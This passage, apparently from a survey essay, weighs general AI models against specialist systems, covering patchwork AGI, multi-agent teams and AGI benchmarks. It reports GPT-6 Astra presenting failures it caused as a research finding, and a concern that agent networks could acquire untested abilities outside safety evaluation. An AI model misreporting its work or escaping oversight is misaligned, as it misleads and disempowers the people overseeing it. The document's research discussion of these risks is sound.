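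Berman and colleagues also tried to avoid overlap with the text that models learn from, where standard exercises such as balancing a pendulum appear often. They invented a game called TwinFlipper, in which the player uses pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. Every model did badly when it controlled the flippers directly. Models did better when they could write a program to do it, but newer models were little better than older ones on their first attempt. The newer models did better on later attempts because they learned more from what had gone wrong.

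This suggests that newer models' advantage on an unfamiliar physical task comes more from learning better than from already having the skill. Under Chollet's definition, this ability to learn counts as intelligence. But the improvement mostly did not last. On a harder navigation course, two of the strongest models did not finish once, even with 20 practice runs.

The robot experiments don't isolate the effect of transfer between fields. GPT-6 Astra trained on far more data than π0.5, with far more computing power, and its training data may well have included robot manuals, control programs and descriptions of people handling objects. The experiments therefore show that a general model can beat a robot specialist on some tasks, but they can't show how much of that ability came from unrelated fields.

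The cyclone experiments suggest a way to test this. Researchers could train two language models of the same size, but replace all the text about robots and handling objects in one model's training data with the same amount of other text. Both would then get the same commands and the same few demonstrations. If the model without the robot material learned almost as quickly as the other, its ability would have to come from text on other subjects.

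## What coordination adds to a group of specialists

GPT-6 Astra operated robot arms with the help of ordinary software that moved the joints. Some researchers expect general intelligence to arrive in a similar way, from many limited systems working together. In these proposals, generality comes mostly from coordination, whereas in Kilov's archipelago it comes from the number of specialists.

### Services that build other services

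In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, such as translation, speech recognition and engineering design, instead of a single artificial mind. Each service performs a limited task but may need broad knowledge to do so. For example, a translation service would work better with some knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry.

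Drexler calls the complete collection *Comprehensive AI Services*. He considers it general because it would include services that develop new services. If general intelligence is the ability to learn and apply an unlimited range of skills, a system that can build any service it lacks would be generally intelligent.

Drexler suggests matching requests with services by giving every request and every service a position in a shared space. Suppose the space has two dimensions, one for how much a task involves images and one for how much it involves medicine. A request to read a chest X-ray might be at (0.9, 0.8), a service that reads retinal photographs at (0.9, 0.9) and a service that checks contracts at (0.1, 0.1). The request is 0.1 from the retinal service and about 1.06 from the contract service, so the system would try the retinal service first, perhaps after training it further. A real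 space would have many more dimensions, but searching it would still be fast. When Drexler was writing, an algorithm could already find the 100 nearest of more than 10 million positions in milliseconds. If no service was close enough, the request would go to a service that trains new ones.

This partly explains how a collection of specialists could enter a new field, although training a new service takes data that may not exist. The matching also depends on what positions in the space represent. If they mostly reflect subject matter, Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem will be placed among the medical services, far from the military service that has the useful idea. If they reflect the structure of a problem, such as a strong force that has to arrive in parts, the tumour and fortress problems could be close together. But then the services would share a way of representing problems, which would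 give Drexler's system some of the common principles that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general capability might also emerge without anyone planning it. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Under their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, AGI first appears in a network of *agents* (AI systems that take actions and use tools to complete a task), none of which is general alone.

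The argument for expecting many specialised agents is mainly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. This demand leads to many specialised agents, along with software that directs work to them. Common communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, help agents find and use one another's skills.

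This explains well why companies would build many specialised agents, but it doesn't show that the agents would cover everything people can do. A market fills the gaps that customers will pay to fill, and people routinely deal with situations too rare to support a product.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

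They would call a group a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no single member could solve, in enough different fields to count as general. But the members' limits in the example come largely from their tools. An agent with both a search engine and the ability to run code might write the whole report alone. A fairer test of what coordination adds would compare the group with one agent that has all of the group's tools.

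Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety testing could miss such a system, because standard tests examine one model at a time. Every agent in a network could pass while the network had abilities that nobody had tested. No single developer would be responsible for the system, and it might be unclear when it had arrived. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents far more capable together. The researchers suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and looking for clusters of agents that keep working together. The network might also hire people for narrow or physical jobs. They argue that it would still be a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

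### Four ways to combine systems

In the simplest arrangement, a general model acts as an orchestrator, breaking a request into steps and calling specialists as tools when it needs them. To get a protein's structure, it sends AlphaFold a sequence of amino acids and receives a set of coordinates. The two systems share only these messages, so nothing that AlphaFold has learned about proteins becomes part of the general model.

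Agents can also delegate to each other without a central orchestrator. An agent that lacks a skill looks for another that has it, describes the job and waits for the result. The agents may share a written record of the work, but each keeps its own internal representations, so the others never learn what it leaves out of its messages.

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides the work inside a single network. At certain layers, a small component called a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, and activates only the best few for each token. If it chooses experts 3 and 7 and gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined output is

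0.8 × E₃(x) + 0.2 × E₇(x),

where x is the token's representation and E₃(x) and E₇(x) are what the two experts make of it. Drexler cites work showing that this design can increase a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation. The experts learn together and share the rest of the network, including the representations they receive and pass on. An "expert" here is only part of a model, and it need not correspond to a subject such as law.

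*Merging* combines the parameters of separate models into one network. Developers usually start with copies of the same model that they have fine-tuned for different tasks. Suppose one parameter was 0.50 in the original, 0.58 after training on law and 0.44 after training on medicine. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.52. The two changes partly cancel out, so the merged model may be worse at each subject than the model trained on it. Merging also requires models with matching designs, which rules out combining a language model with AlphaFold. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds that many of the best models are closed, so outsiders can't get their parameters.

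In a mixture-of-experts model or a merged model, training on one field can improve performance in another, whereas an orchestrator and its tools can only pass results to each other.

### What hand-offs cost

Suppose the financial report takes five steps, and a specialist gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the whole report will be right 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the time. Now suppose the system picks the right specialist for each step only 90 per cent of the time, and the wrong one always fails. Each step then succeeds 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of the time, and the whole report is right only 46 per cent of the time, even though the specialists are as good as before.

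Checking the work makes the report much more likely to succeed. If a checker catches 80 per cent of failed steps and sends them back for a second attempt, each step succeeds about 95.4 per cent of the time and the whole report about 79 per cent. This assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

A checker can't help with a problem that no specialist covers, because the second attempt will fail too. Something has to recast the problem in a form that a specialist can handle, as Gick and Holyoak's students did. Tomašev and colleagues mention that a network could reframe a task when no agent has the skill for it, but they don't explain which part of the network could do this.

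### The Virtual Lab

In a project called the Virtual Lab, researchers at Stanford University and the research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco used general models with narrow scientific tools to find nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* describes how a "principal investigator" agent assembled a team of specialist agents and a critic agent questioned their work. The agents held written meetings, in which people contributed only about 1 per cent of the words.

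Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* that the agents designed a process using three existing protein tools. The agents started from four known nanobodies. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, estimated which mutations were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and the program Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The process used a weighted combination of the scores to select candidates. The agents produced 92 designs, and bacteria could make more than 90 per cent of them as soluble proteins. In laboratory tests, two had gained the ability to bind to recent variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1.

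Two successes from 92 designs is a modest yield, and a nanobody that binds to a virus may still fail to stop an infection. The tools may partly explain the low yield. AlphaFold 3, a newer relative of AlphaFold-Multimer, often failed to detect when mutations had destroyed the binding site for a small molecule. A system that relies on such a tool will repeat the tool's mistakes unless another part of the system catches them.

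The project is also weaker evidence for a patchwork of specialists than the agents' job titles suggest. The immunologist and the computational biologist were the same language model with different instructions. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that this is usual in this kind of research. The protein tools were the real specialists, and they didn't coordinate anything. The way the agents were organised does seem to have mattered, though. Kim, Kwon and colleagues describe how teams with defined roles produced coherent strategies, while groups of generic agents repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a plan.

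### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams much more systematically. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing. The teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average, but the results varied very widely.

On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, an 80.8 per cent improvement. Different agents could study news, company filings and a firm's operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. On planning tasks based on the video game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned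 one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team used much of its computing on messages.

Teams and single agents had the same total amount of computing, so each team member could do less thinking than a single agent. People often use teams because they want to spend more computing on a problem, so these results are mainly about efficiency. Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since one type of team did 5.6 per cent better than single agents on a set of office tasks where single agents scored 62.9 per cent.

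*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six team designs against a single agent on 3,302 problems, using GPT-4.1 throughout. One design, which gradually improves its agents' instructions, scored 79.7 per cent, compared with 76.7 for the single agent. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. One of these, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. In discussing 371 school mathematics problems, its agents changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones.

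Fu and colleagues also found a case that favours dividing the work. On 165 tasks that involved searching for information, reading files and using tools, a design called Jarvis scored 46.7 per cent and the single agent scored 37.6 per cent. Jarvis has a controller that plans the work and assigns the parts, much like Agent A in the financial example, and it used fewer tokens than the single agent. The team ran the test only once, so luck may explain some of the difference. Small effects are especially hard to measure. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two coordination methods with no coordination and detected no difference, but it had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of results, so it could easily have missed a difference.

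Dividing information between agents can itself lower their performance. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Collaboration Tax*, using 32 types of puzzle that a single model could usually solve. They gave two copies of a model half of the information each, so the copies had to talk to find the answer. The *collaboration tax* is the single model's score minus the pair's score. Working in pairs cut the scores of the weakest of the 11 models by roughly half, and stronger models lost less.

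Failing pairs often made up facts, didn't ask each other for missing information, didn't put the two halves together or didn't check the proposed answer. Instructions aimed at all four mistakes recovered about 38 per cent of the loss. This is more encouraging than an earlier study described in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), in which Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways that teams of agents fail and concluded that better instructions were not enough. A group of narrow specialists would always have to work with divided information, since no member would have all of it.

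A team that includes the right expert may still not use it well. Pappu and colleagues had four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On five sets of questions, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member. They still fell short when the researchers told them who the expert was, whereas human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise. For example, if an expert ranks an item first in importance and three others rank it ninth, averaging puts it seventh. Compromising also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

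Teams therefore seem most useful when a task divides into parts that agents can do separately. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies.

### Whether the orchestrator supplies the generality

The main objection to patchwork AGI is that the orchestrator may be the general intelligence and the specialists only its tools. In the Virtual Lab, the language model planned the approach, chose the protein tools and combined their results. The tools would have done nothing without it. The language model could still have discussed the problem sensibly on its own, but with much less basis for choosing one mutation over another.

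Experiments with very small orchestrators seem to answer this objection. Xu and colleagues built one from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than most of the models it directs. It reads the conversation so far and scores each of seven language models and each of three roles (planning, doing the work and checking it). These scores determine which model acts next and in which role. The researchers adjusted fewer than 20,000 parameters by repeatedly testing slightly different versions and combining the best. The resulting system did better than any of the seven models alone, including GPT-5, on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and on four tests that it had not trained for. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports a similar success with a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that writes instructions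 for the models it directs.

An orchestrator evidently doesn't have to be the most capable member of its group. But the models it directs are general-purpose and can break down or recast a problem themselves, so the workers may be supplying the general ability instead of the orchestrator. The small orchestrator also builds on a language model already trained on many subjects, so the number of parameters the researchers adjusted understates how much knowledge it contains.

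Kim, Gu and colleagues found some support for this on web-research tasks. In all three model families they tested, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong one. Across a wider range of teams that mixed strong and weak models, those with an orchestrator still scored 12.6 points lower on average than comparable teams of only strong models. The workers were again general models, so the experiment can't show how a group of narrow specialists would perform.

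### What firms and markets can show

Another reply to the objection comes from human organisations. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a research institute can solve problems that no single polymath could, and Drexler observes that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations. Nobody in an institute has to understand every part of its work. Markets can coordinate people through prices, without a manager or any central understanding of their work. When a large copper mine closes, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers use less of it whether or not they have heard about the closure.

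This shows that a group can do things its coordinator can't, but not that narrow members are enough, because firms and markets consist of people. A manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise can think of using aluminium, redesign the product and retrain the staff. A chemist at the institute can learn enough biology to notice that a colleague's problem resembles one in chemistry. AlphaFold can't do anything comparable. The comparison supports a patchwork of agents that are already fairly general, such as today's language models, much more than a patchwork of specialists.

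### An experiment that could decide it

An *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system, could show where the system's generality comes from. In the full system, a general language model would orchestrate true specialists, such as AlphaFold, a weather model and a program that reads contracts. The test problems would come from many fields, and some would be problems that no single specialist covers.

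One version would keep the language model but replace the specialists with general-purpose tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter. Another would keep the specialists but replace the language model with a simple router trained only to choose which specialist acts next. The router would not be able to solve or reword a problem. Every version would get the same amount of computing.

If the version without specialists still made good progress in most fields, while the router could handle only routine requests, the generality would come from the orchestrator. If the router and the specialists still solved problems in many fields that no specialist could solve alone, coordination itself would be adding something general. Xu and colleagues' system would be a useful starting point for the router, but it would have to direct narrow specialists instead of general models such as GPT-5,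 and work without its own language model.

The router would also need software to convert one specialist's output into another's input, because AlphaFold produces coordinates, the weather model produces maps and the contract program produces text. People could write this software in advance only for the combinations they foresaw. A language model can often write it when an unexpected combination comes up, and this may be a large part of what a general orchestrator contributes.

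## Whether general models overtake specialists

A language model doesn't need to call a specialist system if it can do the task better itself. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this to be rare, because a system that concentrates on proteins should beat one that also has to learn laundry and everything else. Two years ago, the evidence supported this view. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) ranked AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish above every human at their own tasks. They ranked ChatGPT and Gemini level with an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of tasks, and thought that such models were gaining specialist skill extremely slowly. General models have since improved much faster than that, though far more in some fields than in others.

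### Mathematics

In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialist systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem and AlphaProof attempted the others. Together they solved four of the six, which would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof had trained by trial and error on millions of problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

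A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit. DeepMind's model was a general one with extra training in mathematics.

Erdős's unit distance problem, which an AI model solved in May 2026, shows how breadth can help. With *n* points, an evenly spaced row gives *n* − 1 pairs exactly one unit apart and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a somewhat better grid and conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than *n* itself. For infinitely many values of *n*, the AI model constructed sets of points with at least

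n^(1 + δ) pairs,

where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more pairs of points one unit apart. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane. AlphaGeometry 2 could not have found this proof, because its formal language described figures such as lines and circles but could not express a theorem about number systems.

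OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed, with results in eight areas from group theory to cryptography. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI had a version in Lean within a day, so a computer has checked the argument. The company still describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people have to turn into understanding.

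Some of these results took enormous resources. For its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were also two years older than the models that surpassed them. A mathematics specialist built today with the same budget might do as well or better. The results refute the claim that specialists will always lead in their own fields, but they don't show whether general models would still lead if specialists had equal resources.

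### Research calculations in physics

In theoretical physics, the best evidence compares general models with human specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. The researchers doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

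One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime, but the published calculation is for five dimensions. A physicist would have to find the right paper, adapt its equations and write a program that solves them correctly even where they break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as if Gick and Holyoak's students had copied the military solution without adapting it to the tumour.

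GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 21. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the errors were in the experts' solutions. No model solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

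Without web access, Astra still solved 46. Some of the problems depend on detailed formulas that the researchers had not supplied, so the model had probably memorised much of the physics literature. This shows great breadth, but it is weak evidence of transfer, since the model may have learned each topic from papers on that topic.

General models also have an advantage here that doesn't depend on shared principles. A specialist system usually needs a lot of examples and enough users to justify the cost of building it, and many research topics in physics have neither. A general model can cover hundreds of these topics without anyone building a system for each.

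Most of the problems involved extending a known result with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are not good at switching to an easier, related problem when the original is too hard. They also ran each model only once, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so information about the answers may have leaked. Larger projects also cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per run at its highest setting.

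### Designing proteins and predicting them

Protein design comes closest to a direct contest between general and specialist systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. To design a small protein that would attach to the receptor IL-7Rα, a model first proposed how the two might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

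The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists three direct comparisons with specialists.

| Task | OpenAI's general model (per cent successful) | Specialist (per cent successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed structural part | 43.7 | 27.8 (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9 | 17.1 (Proteina) |
| Place a small molecule on a protein | 93 | 50 (DiffDock-L) |

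These results are less one-sided than they look. The 43.7 per cent result came from a model that OpenAI has kept for internal research, and GPT-6.2's three-dimensional designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and DiffDock-L came out before AlphaFold 3, which was much better than earlier methods at placing molecules. OpenAI also warns that memorisation may have affected some benchmarks. A model that has read about a published structure may partly be recalling where the molecule goes.

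In OpenAI's laboratory tests, 35 of 322 small proteins (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, contrasts this with the 19 per cent that RFdiffusion's developers reported in their original paper. The figures come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. OpenAI's tests produced 18 successes on one target and one on another, so the gap could reflect the choice of targets as much as the quality of the designs.

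The 10.9 per cent also depended on a specialist model, which supplied the amino acid sequences for the shapes GPT-6.2 designed and selected the candidates for testing. In a second experiment, the general models did more of the work. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) attached to the target. They also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of the 272 redesigns could still bind. Both tasks were easier than designing a new protein because they started from proteins that already worked.

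General models remain weak at AlphaFold's original task, predicting a whole structure from its sequence. One likely reason is that someone designing a protein can choose a shape that is easy to reason about, while prediction has to work for whatever shapes evolution has produced. AlphaFold also has layers built for this task, which compare related sequences and track the distances between amino acids. Few of the patterns it uses appear in textbooks in a form that a language model could learn.

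### Maps, atoms and chess positions

Weather forecasting is a harder field for language models because its data are not text. Pangu-Weather describes the atmosphere with 69 quantities at each of about a million points, or roughly 72 million numbers per forecast step. Even at one token per number, a language model would have to write nearly 80 times as many tokens for each step as GPT-6 Astra produced for all 50 physics problems. Pangu-Weather calculates all the numbers together within seconds. But a general model need not write its forecasts as text. A broad scientific model of the kind Ho proposes could take in and produce whole maps.

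Simulating atoms requires even faster predictions. An *interatomic potential* calculates the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. A simulation uses these forces to move every atom a tiny distance, then recalculates them. If each step covers a millionth of a nanosecond, simulating one nanosecond takes a million predictions. A specialist that needed a hundredth of a second for each prediction would finish in under three hours. A general model that needed ten seconds would take almost four months, even if its predictions were equally accurate.

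Many specialist models in this field also have physics built in. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. Developers can design a network to guarantee this whatever its training data, but a language model that reads coordinates as text has to learn it from examples and may sometimes get it wrong.

Chess engines benefit from speed, but better judgement can make up for less search. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A language model that reasons through moves in words examines far fewer than 80,000 a second, so it would need better judgement than AlphaZero's to play as well. A general model is more likely to match Stockfish by writing a chess engine than by thinking about each move.

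Cost can decide which system people use when both are accurate enough. Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B* describes a current protein specialist with 6 billion parameters. Such a network needs roughly two operations per parameter for each amino acid, so a protein of 300 amino acids takes about 3.6 trillion operations, which a modern AI chip can do in around a hundredth of a second. Predicting the structure takes some further computing. If a general model could do the same job for $2.33 per protein, its average cost for a physics problem, covering the more than 200 million proteins in AlphaFold's database would cost about $470 million.

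### Solving, calling and building

When a general model calls a specialist such as AlphaFold, the specialist still makes the prediction, and removing it shows how much the general model can do alone. Astra does fairly well on this test in physics, because its tools were general ones, such as web search and code, and it solved nearly as many problems offline. Applying the test to GPT-6.2's laboratory results in designing new proteins would require another experiment, in which GPT-6.2 also wrote the sequences and chose the candidates.

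Some systems combine general and specialist models more closely. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* feeds the internal representations of ESM3, a protein specialist, into the language model Qwen3, which then reasons step by step about what a protein does. Qwen3 receives much more than a finished answer, but it still depends on ESM3 to interpret the sequence. *AMix-2* (2026) instead puts amino acids and words in the same token space, so one network learns to handle both. It is meant to replace separate models for separate protein tasks, which would make it general within protein science but not across all fields.

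A general model might also build the specialist. It could write the code, train a network on weather maps and then leave the forecasting to that network. The best forecaster would still be a specialist, but the general model would be able to create forecasters, much as Drexler's AI services build other services.

Inventing better ways to train networks is still difficult for these models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as a recent human invention that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and a model could train a useful weather specialist with published methods.

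### Ordinary professional work

Most jobs are less clearly defined than a proof or a calculation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

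In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra had solved almost every problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection, where someone else had already chosen each question and made sure it had a definite answer.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models the following month. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. The standard is strict, and work that meets most of the requirements can still save an employee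 time. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

Results from freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a project as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the benchmark began.

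These failures aren't evidence in favour of specialist AI systems, because the tasks combine several skills. A network trained only to draw charts might produce a cleaner one than Fable 5.1 did, but it would not be able to identify which finding the chart should emphasise. Human professionals still do these tasks better, and although they are specialists, they also use a good deal of general knowledge.

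### The specialisation claim that survives

General models have gone far beyond the specialists that led mathematics in 2024, and they have overtaken some older specialists in protein design. Goldfeder and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong if it means that the best system in a field will always be a specialist. Specialists are still much cheaper and usually more accurate when people need the same kind of prediction millions of times from data such as weather maps or the positions of atoms. No one could have predicted this division from the no-free-lunch theorem, because it treats all fields alike.

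It is not yet known whether a specialist would beat a general model given equal resources. Training ESMC 6B took 2.37 × 10²³ operations, less than OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and today's leading general models have used far more. A protein specialist with a comparable budget might regain the lead on every task in the table. But few organisations would spend that much on proteins alone, while the developer of a general model can spread the cost over mathematics, programming and other uses that customers pay for, so the general model will often have the larger budget.

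Even a general model that became more accurate than AlphaFold would probably not replace it for routine use. The general model's developers could use it to solve many difficult cases, train a small specialist on the answers, and use the specialist for the next 200 million proteins.

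## How tests and laws decide what counts as general

A general model that hands work to specialists counts as general by some standards but not others. Suppose a company connects a protein-structure predictor, a weather model and a chess engine to a language model, which sends each request to one of them. In a cheap version, the language model is small and can only choose a specialist. In an expensive version, it is a leading general model that can also handle requests itself. The two versions are equally good at proteins, weather and chess.

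### Breadth and performance

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on two scales. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions, in which *performance* is how a system compares with people on a given task and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe levels of AI performance. An "Emerging" system roughly matches an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly defined set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A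 general system's level depends on how well it does most of those tasks.

A superhuman chess engine is still a narrow system. Connecting it to two other specialist systems doesn't make the combination general, because it covers only three fields and can't learn a fourth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think two categories, narrow and general, are too few and propose five degrees of generality. Zhang and colleagues add a "broad" category between the two for systems that do varied tasks in several fields, which would suit the combination well.

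The expensive version gets roughly the rating its language model would get alone, since three more fields make little difference to "most tasks". In 2024 that rating would have been "Emerging". A rating is harder to give now because leading models solve physics problems that would take a world expert a day, but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on every task in its latest test. Their level depends on which kind of task is more typical. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to make the framework easier to apply by setting out the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

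### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a score based on human abilities. They count an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of mental test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

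Suppose a system is better at mathematics than any human but lacks five of the other abilities. It gets 10 points for mathematics, the same as a well-educated adult, and further progress in mathematics would not raise its score. It gets nothing for the five abilities it lacks. With full marks for the remaining four, it scores 50 per cent. With half marks for those four, it scores 10 + 4 × 5, or 30 per cent.

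Real AI systems have had almost equally uneven scores. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall, with zero for reasoning about new problems, storing memories, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but still zero for storing memories.

Equal weights prevent one superhuman ability from dominating the total, but they still let strength in some abilities make up for the absence of others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board. It compares different ways of combining the scores, using an exponent *p*. If each ability has a score *s* between 0 and 1, such a combination has the form

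total = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. A system with full marks for five abilities and none for the other five scores 0.5 when *p* is 1 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and its score approaches zero as *p* does. GPT-5 would also score zero in that limit, because it lacked one ability completely. That seems too strict, since a person with severe amnesia may be unable to store new memories but can still reason about many subjects. Choosing *p* means judging how far one ability can compensate for another.

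Protein structures, weather and chess are not on the list, so the specialists add almost nothing to the score of either version of the imagined system. If the expensive version used GPT-5, it would score about 57 per cent with or without them. The cheap version might earn a few points for reading. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test to measure core cognitive abilities rather than specialised professional knowledge.

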